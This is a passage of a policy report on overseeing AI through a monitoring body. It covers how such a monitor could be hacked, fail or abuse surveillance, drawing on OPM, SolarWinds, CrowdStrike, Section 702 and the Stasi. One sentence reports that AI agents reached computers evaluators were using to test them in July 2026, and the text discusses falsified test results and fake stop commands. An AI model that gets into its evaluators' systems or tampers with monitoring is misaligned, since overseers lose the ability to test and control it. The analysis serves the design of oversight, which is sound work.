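| Build the shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks | AI companies |
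| Test the models | Public-interest institutions, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil liberties group | Not settled in detail, but tied to guaranteed access |

Companies would commit both money and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw its funding or its access and keep its reputation for providing the other. The specialists would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and have the body admit that its early results should be trusted only provisionally.

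This plan avoids the Minerals Management Service's mistake of giving one office conflicting jobs. It also directs industry money to testing tools, where bias should be easiest to detect because outside engineers can inspect a tool more readily than an evaluator's private judgement. The plan doesn't specify where enough neutral money would come from. If Congress provided it, the standards would be exposed to political pressure instead.

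If every evaluator uses software that the labs paid for and helped build, the evaluators will also share its blind spots, and the labs will know the tests better than anyone. KPMG needed a leak to find out what its inspectors would look at, but the labs would have that advantage without one. To prevent this, evaluators would need to write some of their own tests and keep them secret.

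## What happens if the monitor is hacked or breaks down?

An intruder could copy the monitor's files, including secret tests that are useful only while they stay secret, change its records or send a false command in its name. The monitor's service could also stop, with or without an intruder. These problems need different defences. For example, a spare copy of the database helps a crashed monitor restart, but it doesn't stop anyone from sending a false command.

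### The theft of America's vetting files

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used to run background checks for most of the federal government. People who wanted a security clearance gave it details of their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. In 2014 and 2015 intruders copied these records. OPM (2015) put the number of people affected at 21.5 million. It first estimated that the intruders had taken the fingerprints of about 1.1 million of them, then raised the figure to 5.6 million after finding more archived records. The Japan Times (2015) reported that some files covered mental health and financial history, and that American officials considered China the leading suspect. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as "absurd logic".

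According to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), the hackers who breached the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) took manuals first, then background checks in July and August 2014. In December they took 4.2 million personnel records through a connected data centre at the Interior Department. They copied the fingerprints in March 2015, less than a month before OPM noticed the intrusion.

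House Republicans blamed OPM's leaders for neglecting basic protections, according to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*. These included strong multi-factor authentication, which requires users to log in with more than a password. The agency's inspector general had issued warnings for years.

Other agencies couldn't protect their staff from OPM's mistakes, however good their own security was. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing. OPM didn't hold the CIA's files, so an American "diplomat" missing from the stolen records might look like a spy. An AI lab would be in a similar position if it guarded an unreleased model carefully and then had to give a copy to a careless monitor.

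### What the telephone hackers reached

A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. In 2024 investigators found that a Chinese hacking group, which they called Salt Typhoon, had got deep into these companies' networks. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the victims included nine or more American providers and dozens abroad.

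The FBI and CISA said in a joint statement that the hackers stole customers' call records, got into the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The hackers could therefore have learned which suspected spies the United States was watching.

It is less clear that the wiretap systems let the hackers in. A senior FBI official said these systems were not necessarily the first way in at every company, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the victims, the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. So Salt Typhoon is good evidence that spies want what such systems hold, but weaker evidence that the 1994 law caused the break-ins.

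Getting the hackers out was also hard. The Record quoted a senior official who could not say for certain that the hackers had gone, because investigators were still working out how far they had got. According to EPIC, a privacy campaign group, the FBI took the unprecedented step of recommending that Americans switch from ordinary text messages to end-to-end encrypted ones, which the phone company can't read. Nine years earlier, the FBI's director had warned that encryption was hindering his investigators.

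### Why access for the authorities attracts intruders

That earlier campaign prompted 15 computer scientists and security specialists to respond. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, examined demands that technology companies guarantee police access to encrypted messages and phones. They accepted that police should be able to carry out lawful surveillance, but they thought guaranteed access would make everybody less secure, for three reasons:

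1. It would keep old secrets exposed. Many services create a new key for each conversation and then delete it, so an intruder can read only what passes through during the break-in. A permanent key for the police would open the older conversations too.
2. It would make systems more complicated. Every new feature can interact with the others in ways that nobody expected, and engineers have trouble testing a feature that is meant to work without the user noticing.
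3. It would concentrate the prize. Whoever stole the police's keys could read everything the police could. Police also want access quickly, which makes it impractical to store the keys offline or split them among several holders.

Attackers have exploited surveillance access built for governments before. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, through the lawful-access feature of a Vodafone telephone switch. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also examined switches built to meet the US government's wiretap requirements and found security problems in every one.

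The argument applies only partly to AI. Most AI companies can already read their users' conversations, so a monitor wouldn't have to weaken any encryption to see them. But it would create another copy of those conversations and put the secrets of competing labs in one place. Abelson and colleagues also applied their argument to direct access to readable data, citing Google, where Chinese hackers got into a database of the people whose accounts the authorities were watching.

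The longer a monitor keeps data, the more an intruder can steal. Suppose an intruder goes unnoticed for 90 days. If the monitor deletes conversations after a week, the intruder can get at most 97 days of them. If it keeps them for two years, the intruder can get up to 820 days, more than eight times as much.

| What the monitor might hold | What an intruder could do | How the monitor could reduce the risk |
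|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Run them without safeguards or give them to a rival | Test them on the lab's own computers |
| Test results | Learn which safeguards fail, and how | Delete the details of an attack once the lab has fixed the flaw |
| Users' conversations | Blackmail people or identify a reporter's sources | Leave them with the company and request particular ones |
| Stop commands | Switch off a hospital's software, or cancel a genuine order | Have someone at the company confirm each order by another route |

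Each precaution has a drawback. Testers who work on a lab's computers depend on the lab's cooperation, and a confirmation call takes time in an emergency. A monitor that deletes old attacks can't easily test them on next year's model.

### When the monitoring software carries the attack

In 2020 hackers used monitoring software to break into the organisations that relied on it. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that let technicians watch all the machines on their network from one screen. The hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the system that SolarWinds used to assemble its software and hid their own code in Orion's updates. SolarWinds, unaware of the added code, put its digital signature on the updates as usual to prove that they came from the company, and about 18,000 customers installed them.

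The hackers carried out further intrusions at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. At some, they forged login credentials and read email as if they worked there. One of the nine agencies was the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for defending the government's civilian networks. Its central intrusion detection system, Einstein, missed the attack because it mainly looked for known threats. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the attack in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools.

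The government ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion immediately, so they lost a tool for watching their networks when they most needed it.

As far as anyone has shown, the hackers wanted to spy and didn't alter government records. But someone with the same access to an AI monitor could change a model's test result from a fail to a pass, or send a lab a convincing fake order to shut down. Falsified records can do more damage than stolen ones because officials act on the false information. The lab, the testers and the monitor could guard against altered results cheaply by each keeping their own copy of every result and comparing them regularly. This would reveal whether an intruder had changed one copy, but not whether the original result was false.

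Spies and criminals are not the only possible intruders, since in July 2026 AI agents reached computers that evaluators were using to test them.

### An outage without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon look for 21 pieces of input when it had only 20. Falcon runs deep inside Windows so that malicious software can't easily switch it off, which also meant that its error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's program for checking updates missed the fault because it had a bug too.

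CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had received it, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, some emergency call centres lost service, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update had affected less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Organisations that used another company's security software kept working. If the law required every AI system to run the same monitoring software, a similar mistake could stop them all. CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release updates in stages. If it had sent the faulty update to 1 percent of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An AI monitor could also release its routine updates in stages, though probably not an emergency order.

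A monitor's designers also have to decide what AI systems should do when they lose contact with it. If the systems keep running, someone who wants to escape monitoring has a reason to knock the monitor offline. If they stop, every monitor outage stops the AI systems too. Even a monitor that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year.

A compromise is to give each system a permit that lasts for, say, 24 hours. Most outages would end before the permits ran out. But a dangerous system could keep running for up to a day after the monitor refused to renew its permit. The monitor could keep a separate command for stopping a system at once, but it would then have to protect that command from theft.

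### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Some proposals would put the controls in the chips themselves. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. They wanted to catch people smuggling banned chips into China. Some policymakers and commentators had gone further and suggested chips that somebody could disable remotely.

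Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, objected that August. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would be sure to look for. A company can usually fix bad software with an update, but it can't easily change a chip it has already sold. Reber's main precedent was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and would have held the keys to. He rejected the comparison between kill switches and features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because those features are optional and the owner controls them.

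Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to take this position. It had sold about $17 billion of products to China in its previous financial year, roughly 13 percent of its revenue. A few days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. A chip that the US government could switch off would be very hard to sell in China. These interests don't make the security argument wrong. Abelson and colleagues, who had no product to sell, had reached much the same conclusion about the Clipper Chip.

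Supporters of chip-based verification reply that checking a chip's location is very different from being able to disable it. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is inconclusive, since the network may have been busy. An intruder who took over the server could report false locations but couldn't turn off any chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software that used this kind of timing, so the company evidently considers at least a voluntary version safe enough.

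This reply doesn't cover "offline licensing", which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described in 2024. Under that scheme, a chip needs a fresh licence after doing a certain amount of work. Someone who stole the key for signing licences could let smuggled chips run forever, and an attack that disabled the licensing office could eventually stop every chip that depended on it. Nvidia's objection is much stronger here, because the chips would stop working without a regular message from a single office.

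### Fix the flaw or use it?

Suppose an AI monitor discovered a jailbreak that worked on nearly every model, including Chinese ones. It could tell the developers, who could then protect their users, or it could keep the flaw secret so that American spies might use it against foreign systems.

The NSA both breaks into foreign computers and helps to protect American ones, so it has long had to choose between reporting the software flaws it finds and exploiting them. It found a serious flaw in Windows, built a hacking tool around it, and reportedly used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. After the NSA lost the tool, Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, reportedly following a warning from the agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April.

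In May hackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health service trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that they had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. American and British officials blamed North Korea.

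The NSA isn't solely responsible, since the victims could have installed Microsoft's fix two months earlier. But they would have had five more years to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it. A committee of US agencies now decides which flaws the government should disclose, and it published its rules in November 2017. The NSA also publicly took credit for reporting another important Windows flaw, which Microsoft fixed in January 2020.

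Agencies sometimes keep flaws secret even when they have no evident plan to use them. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 study, commissioned by CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA withheld the study from the public for four years, despite pressure from Congress to release it. Senator Ron Wyden thinks earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon attacks.

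Wyden may be too confident, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses in the study for early reconnaissance but not to get into the American networks. Publicity doesn't guarantee strict rules either. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* that the Federal Communications Commission adopted safeguards in response to Salt Typhoon and later rolled them back, and that the senators' proposed replacement would be voluntary.

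A similar conflict over AI research became public in December 2026. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had told the government that their AI systems were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether they all did. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted to limit any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency.

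Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research from the labs, which is a defensive reason. The NSA also acted defensively in public when it urged organisations on 2 December to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. No public evidence shows that it wanted to keep the discoveries for its own spying. Still, the agency with the most to gain from secretly breaking codes was also advising on who could study their weaknesses, and outsiders could not check its motives.

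In their joint response on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies announced no pause. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

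They argued that research should continue because systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and because slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. The companies also plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. These arguments support research more strongly than they support leaving the labs to protect the results. If a spy can steal a lab's discovery, the lab's research could speed up the adversary's.

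VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack top models in tests and handle a sudden encryption crisis. He also reports that it already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. But an AI monitor inside the NSA would share the agency's reasons to keep flaws secret. Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations warn that a testing body could turn into an offshoot of the intelligence agencies without their protections. They also warn that if it stayed too far from those agencies, dangerous abilities might go unexamined until an adversary found them. A reasonable compromise would be for the NSA to help guard the monitor's computers, while the law required the monitor to report flaws to developers by default.

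### Would several small bodies be safer?

Small organisations are often easy to break into, which is the usual objection to splitting the monitor's work among many of them so that no single break-in exposes everything. They may have only a few security staff, and they can't match the salaries that banks and technology companies pay. Britain's Electoral Commission, a small independent body, held copies of the electoral register with the names and addresses of about 40 million people. Hackers got in during August 2021 because the Commission hadn't installed available security updates, and it didn't notice the break-in until October 2022.

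A large central office can be careless too. The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that OPM spent $2 million on preventing attacks in 2015, while the Department of Agriculture spent $39 million. Democrats on the House committee disputed the investigation behind these figures, partly because it left out the role of contractors. Spending a lot doesn't guarantee safety either, since the NSA's tools were stolen. After the OPM theft, the government still kept the vetting files together. It created a new central bureau for background checks and had the Defense Department build and protect the bureau's computer systems.

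Suppose one well-defended central monitor holds all the files of five labs and has a 5 percent chance of a serious break-in each year. The alternative is five small bodies, each holding one lab's files and each with a 15 percent chance.

| | One central monitor | Five small bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one break-in in a year | 5% | 56% |
| Average number of labs whose files are stolen in a year | 0.25 | 0.75 |
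| Chance of losing all five labs' files in a year | 5% | 0.008% |

On these invented numbers, the small bodies lose three times as much on average but almost never lose everything at once. The central monitor is the better choice unless losing all five labs' files together is more than about 15 times as bad as losing one lab's. That seems unlikely for test reports but more plausible for stop commands, because an intruder who could switch off every major AI system on the same day could leave hospitals and banks with no alternative. So it could make sense to keep the most sensitive files in one well-protected place but spread out the ability to stop systems.

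The last row of the table also assumes that the break-ins are independent, and common-cause failures would make a total loss more likely. The nine federal agencies in the SolarWinds case had separate staff and networks, but the same update let the hackers into all of them. Small AI monitors would be tempted to buy the same security software, or to pay one expert organisation to protect them all. Sharing a supplier would probably make each monitor harder to break into, but an intruder who got into the supplier might be able to reach every one.

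## Have agencies with wide surveillance powers abused them?

The officials who run a monitor already have access to its computers, while a spy would have to break in. If the monitor stores people's conversations with AI systems, those officials can look up what a particular person has asked, planned or confessed, which might include a debt, an abortion or a plan to report an employer to the police. These conversations can reveal more than a record of whom someone called, because they often show what the person is thinking of doing next.

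Test results and national usage counts reveal little or nothing about individuals, although a count for a single newsroom or clinic might. An official who searches for a reporter's name in a database of conversations could find the reporter's sources, while the same search in a database of test results will find nothing.

Monitoring conversations would expose innocent people even if every official were honest. Suppose 100 million people use AI systems and 100 of them are planning an attack. If software flags 90 of those 100 but also flags one in every thousand innocent users, officials would have to look through the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people to find the 90.

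### From communists to students

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes to disrupt political groups. It began with the American Communist Party, which had links to the Soviet Union. The FBI added a small socialist party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, black nationalist groups in 1967 and the student left in 1968. It approved 2,370 operations in all. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and tried to get people fired. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King secret recordings of his private life, with a letter that he understood as a suggestion to kill himself.

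The Church Committee, a US Senate committee that investigated intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that FBI headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The FBI had investigated the NAACP, a mainstream civil rights organisation, for over 25 years to see whether it had communist connections, although an early report had found that it tended to avoid communists. The stated purpose was to find "subversion", a term so vague that no finding could end the investigation.

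Presidents of both parties also used the FBI for political purposes. Franklin Roosevelt asked it to file the names of people who had sent him telegrams opposing his defence policy. Lyndon Johnson asked it to run checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election. Neither needed a new agency or law, because the FBI already had the files and agents.

This surveillance led to few convictions. Congress's auditors estimated that 1.3 percent of the FBI's domestic intelligence investigations in 1974 ended in a conviction. Intelligence work can also prevent violence without a trial, but the auditors found that investigators got advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal, in only about 2 percent of cases.

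Activists and a journalist exposed COINTELPRO, not the people responsible for supervising the FBI. In March 1971, activists burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed the files to newspapers and politicians. One page contained the unexplained word "COINTELPRO", and the television reporter Carl Stern successfully sued the government for documents explaining it. The Senate investigated later, after newspapers reported on spying by the CIA.

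### The Stasi's 280,000 people

In East Germany, political surveillance was an official purpose of the state. The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, described itself as the "shield and sword" of the ruling party. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 East Germans. Informants reported on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes their spouses.

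The Stasi often used what it learned against people without arresting them. Its officers spread rumours about a dissident, arranged setbacks at work and turned friends against each other, until the person gave up politics without knowing why life had gone wrong. Details about the person's private life were very useful for this. East Germany's constitution guaranteed the privacy of letters and phone calls, but no independent court or parliament could make the Stasi obey it.

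Citizens secured the evidence themselves by occupying Stasi offices in December 1989 and January 1990, partly to stop officers from destroying files. From 1992, people could read what the Stasi had written about them.

The Stasi is better evidence of how much labour mass surveillance used to take than of how likely a democratic monitor is to abuse its powers, because it served a dictatorship. Suppose each of East Germany's 16 million people had held ten chatbot conversations a week, and an officer needed two minutes to read each one. Reading them all would have taken about 133,000 people working full time, which is more than the Stasi's entire paid staff. At a tenth of a cent per conversation, an AI model could read them all for $160,000 a week. A government would no longer have to recruit, pay and trust that many readers, any of whom might refuse or tell others about the work.

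### Inspectors in Iraq

A monitor that belongs to many countries might be safer because no single government gives it orders, but it can still depend on governments for staff and equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid much of the evidence, so the inspectors needed specialists and eavesdropping equipment. They borrowed most of these from governments, particularly the United States.

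The units that hid weapons material also protected Saddam Hussein, so intercepted messages about their movements could help an inspector find a hidden document or help a foreign government plan a coup. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq for its own purposes. The newspapers relied partly on insiders, including people close to the UN Secretary-General. In March the *Post* added that American intelligence had hidden antennas in the inspectors' video equipment without telling UNSCOM.

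American officials replied that the eavesdropping had supported the inspections, and some of it had. Secrecy and function creep led to the abuse, and UNSCOM's dependence on one member's technology made it possible.

Iraq had been obstructing the inspectors for months before they left in December 1998, just ahead of American and British air strikes. The newspaper reports appeared after the inspectors had left, but made it much harder to send the same organisation back. A year later, the UN replaced it with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan. Inspections didn't resume until November 2002.

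A worldwide AI monitor would have the same staffing problem, because most of the people who can examine a frontier model or a large data centre work in the United States or China. China would have good reason to wonder whether an American inspector was also spying. If one inspector turned out to be a spy, the world might be unable to monitor Chinese AI, including its dangers, for years.

### Searching Americans' messages

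Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, partly because of what the Church Committee had found. Thirty years later it passed Section 702, which allows intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' calls, emails and messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted about 350,000 targets in 2025 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). The agencies may not target Americans, but they collect whatever Americans write to the targets.

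The FBI can search its part of this collection for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. A search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime. A surveillance court opinion published in 2023 revealed that FBI staff had made more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. One analyst ran a batch search for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only eight of the search terms had foreign ties that could justify it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the FBI has also admitted to improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020.

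The FBI searched for people on both sides of American politics, which suggests the searches had more to do with convenience than with partisan orders. They were an example of function creep. The agencies had collected the messages to learn about foreigners, but once the messages were in a database, the FBI could search them for an American in a few seconds.

The Justice Department's oversight lawyers found this abuse by auditing samples of the searches, and they reported the violations to the court. They could audit the searches because each one left a record. But the audits came after the searches, and the public learned about the searches for protesters almost three years after the protests.

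The number of searches has since fallen sharply. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, gives these totals for FBI searches about Americans:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The number of searches fell by more than half before Congress changed the law, while the FBI was tightening its own rules under pressure from the court. In April 2024 Congress wrote many of those rules into law and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The number of searches rose 34 percent in 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase.

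These totals are less precise than they look. The FBI counts each search term once, however many times its staff use it. If it searches for 50 names in one batch and only one belongs to an American, it counts all 50. One American can also account for several terms, such as a passport number and three email addresses.

The FBI's compliance with the search rules has apparently improved too. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog that reviews intelligence programmes, found that 98.5 percent of the FBI's searches about Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). At that rate, about 110 of the searches in 2025 would have broken them. Each search now needs approval in advance, and two audits follow.

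By contrast, searches concerning politicians, journalists, religious organisations and similar groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, or from one in 24 of all searches to about one in nine. These searches may be proper, for instance if foreign hackers are attacking a senator's email, but a government hoping to spy on its critics would also make searches of this kind.

PCLOB staff also worried that the FBI might now be searching too little. Officials told them that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear for their careers were discouraging agents from searching. The total falls whether agents skip improper searches or useful ones, so the drop doesn't measure how much safety the country gave up for privacy.

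Limits on what Section 702 collects provide some protection against abuse. In 2014 every member of the Board agreed that the programme would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because agencies may not use it to monitor any American comprehensively. The FBI also receives data on only about 3 percent of the targets. An AI monitor could copy this by receiving conversations only from accounts that a company's software had flagged. Its officials could still abuse the data they received, but they couldn't look up people whose accounts hadn't been flagged.

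The lawful purposes of surveillance can also expand. In 2024 Congress allowed agencies to use Section 702 against international drug trafficking and to vet foreigners who apply to travel to the United States. Members voted for these changes in public, which makes them very different from COINTELPRO, but the changes still let more officials search the database of people's messages for more reasons. An AI monitor set up to look for bioweapons could expand in the same way, with each new purpose seeming reasonable when Congress approved it.

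### Who watches the watchers?

One response to these cases is to have someone independent supervise the monitor. The United States and Britain have tried several ways of doing this with their intelligence agencies.

| | US surveillance court | PCLOB | Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it approves in advance | The yearly rules for Section 702, but not each target | Nothing | Warrants, after a minister has signed them |
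| What it can do about a violation | Order changes, such as deleting data | Investigate, publish and recommend | Refuse a warrant, inspect agencies and report serious errors |
| Who can remove its members | Nobody easily, since they are federal judges with life tenure | The president, if the 2025 dismissals stand | Parliament, by a vote of both Houses |

The American court can reject the government's surveillance requests. According to ODNI's report, the court refused in February 2025 to let the government use Section 702 against drug traffickers because the rules for the NSA and CIA didn't spell out the stricter standard that protects Americans. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the new version in April. Outside lawyers must now take part in the yearly hearings, where judges once heard only from the government.

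The court's main weakness is that it relies on the government for most of what it knows about violations. It has also accepted a bad argument. From 2006 it repeatedly let the NSA collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls because the government argued that the whole collection was "relevant" to terrorism investigations. In March 2013 James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists documents proving that it did.

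The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has no power to stop a surveillance programme, but it helped to end the bulk collection of phone records. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended the collection the next year. A watchdog that can read secret files and publish its conclusions can therefore have a lot of influence, if it stays independent.

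In January 2025 the Trump administration fired the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a five-member board that needs three for a quorum. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* notes that Trump had nominated two of the three in 2018. Those two, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued.

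Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May that the dismissals were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). He wrote that if the president could fire members at will, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were meant to oversee (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). But in July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended his order while it considered the case.

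The members' position has weakened since then. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* describes a 2026 Supreme Court ruling that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. A board that only investigates and advises might still be an exception. In November, James (2026) was still calling on the court to protect the board's independence (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

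PCLOB had stopped working properly before the firings. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that its staff were preparing to operate without a quorum because presidents and the Senate had left seats empty. Its members come from both parties, which should make them hard to capture, but the same president can remove them or decline to fill their seats, so the five-member board is vulnerable to what engineers call a common-cause failure. An overseer for an AI monitor would be harder to disable if members stayed in office until their successors arrived, although that rule wouldn't help if the president could fire them.

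PCLOB's 2026 report on Section 702 came from its staff, without a vote by a quorum of the board. Civil liberties groups dismissed it as the work of a single member who sided with the administration. Their complaint is fair when applied to the report's recommendations. The finding that the FBI had improved is better supported, because the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general had reached similar conclusions in 2025.

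Britain's Commissioner is a senior judge whose office has the most direct control over individual operations. A minister signs a warrant to intercept someone's communications, and a judge from the Commissioner's office then decides whether to approve it. In an emergency, the agency can start before a judge approves the warrant, but a judge must review it within three working days. The prime minister appoints the Commissioner to three-year terms, so a Commissioner who wants another term has some reason to avoid conflict with the government.

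The British judges also depend on what agencies tell them. In 2019 the security service MI5 admitted to the Commissioner that it had lost proper control over how its staff copied, stored and deleted intercepted data. Judges had been approving warrants assuming that these safeguards worked. A tribunal later ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully since 2014. For an AI monitor, it would be safer if the overseer automatically received a record of every search, so that it didn't have to wait for the agency to report its own failures.

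### What happens when the power expires?

Section 702 had an expiry date, one of the safeguards that Mehta proposed for his AI coordinator. Congress let the law lapse on 12 June 2026, but the agencies kept collecting. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order in force on that date stays valid until it expires. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, dates the court's latest yearly approval to 17 March 2026, so the collection can continue until March 2027.

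Politics contributed to the lapse. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Many of these Democrats had been willing to renew the same powers under someone they trusted more. An AI monitor could likewise lose its legal basis if legislators stopped trusting the person in charge, even if it was catching dangerous systems.

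In November, the heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. Jay Clayton, the head of national intelligence, also leads the administration's AI task force. More than 25 civil society groups opposed attaching the law to the annual defence bill without a proper debate, and asked Congress to require a warrant for searches about Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the question was still open on 18 November.

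A court may settle the warrant question first. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to hold that certain searches for information about Americans need a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case is now on appeal. Such challenges are rare because most people never find out that an agency has searched for information about them. ODNI counted only six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it planned to use certain kinds of intelligence surveillance.

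Because of the expiry date, the government now has to ask for its powers back, and its critics can demand something in return. The date has been less effective at stopping surveillance. Nine months is a long time for an AI monitor to keep reading conversations after the legislature has stopped authorising it, and an expiry date doesn't erase what officials have already learned.

### Abuse without a centre

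The FBI, the Stasi and the NSA were all large central agencies, so smaller ones might behave better. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) tested that idea in *From Democracies to Autocracies* by comparing six surveillance, policing and military AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They rated a system as more centralised if the government's leaders controlled it closely and it drew on many sources of data.

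The most centralised systems were in China and Russia. In Xinjiang, police combined medical, location, electricity and phone data on the Uyghur minority and used it to choose people for detention. Moscow's metro introduced facial recognition payment as a convenience for passengers. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting, and some former protesters said officers had arrested them before public holidays, although no protest had begun. Russia's law on biometric data exempts the security services, so extending the system from fares to arrests broke no rule.

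The most fragmented system was in the United States, where Flock Safety, a private company, supplies cameras that read car number plates in more than 6,000 cities. Its customers include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations, and each customer owns the data from its own cameras. Police officers must give a reason for each search, but many give one so vague that an auditor can't tell whether the search was proper. Federal agencies have bypassed state privacy laws through informal arrangements with local users. Sania and colleagues found that the company could not detect abuse by its users, and that responsibility was so scattered that nobody was clearly in a position to fix it.

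Misuse also becomes more likely as more organisations gain access. If 1,000 organisations can search a shared network and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously misusing it in a year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 63 percent.

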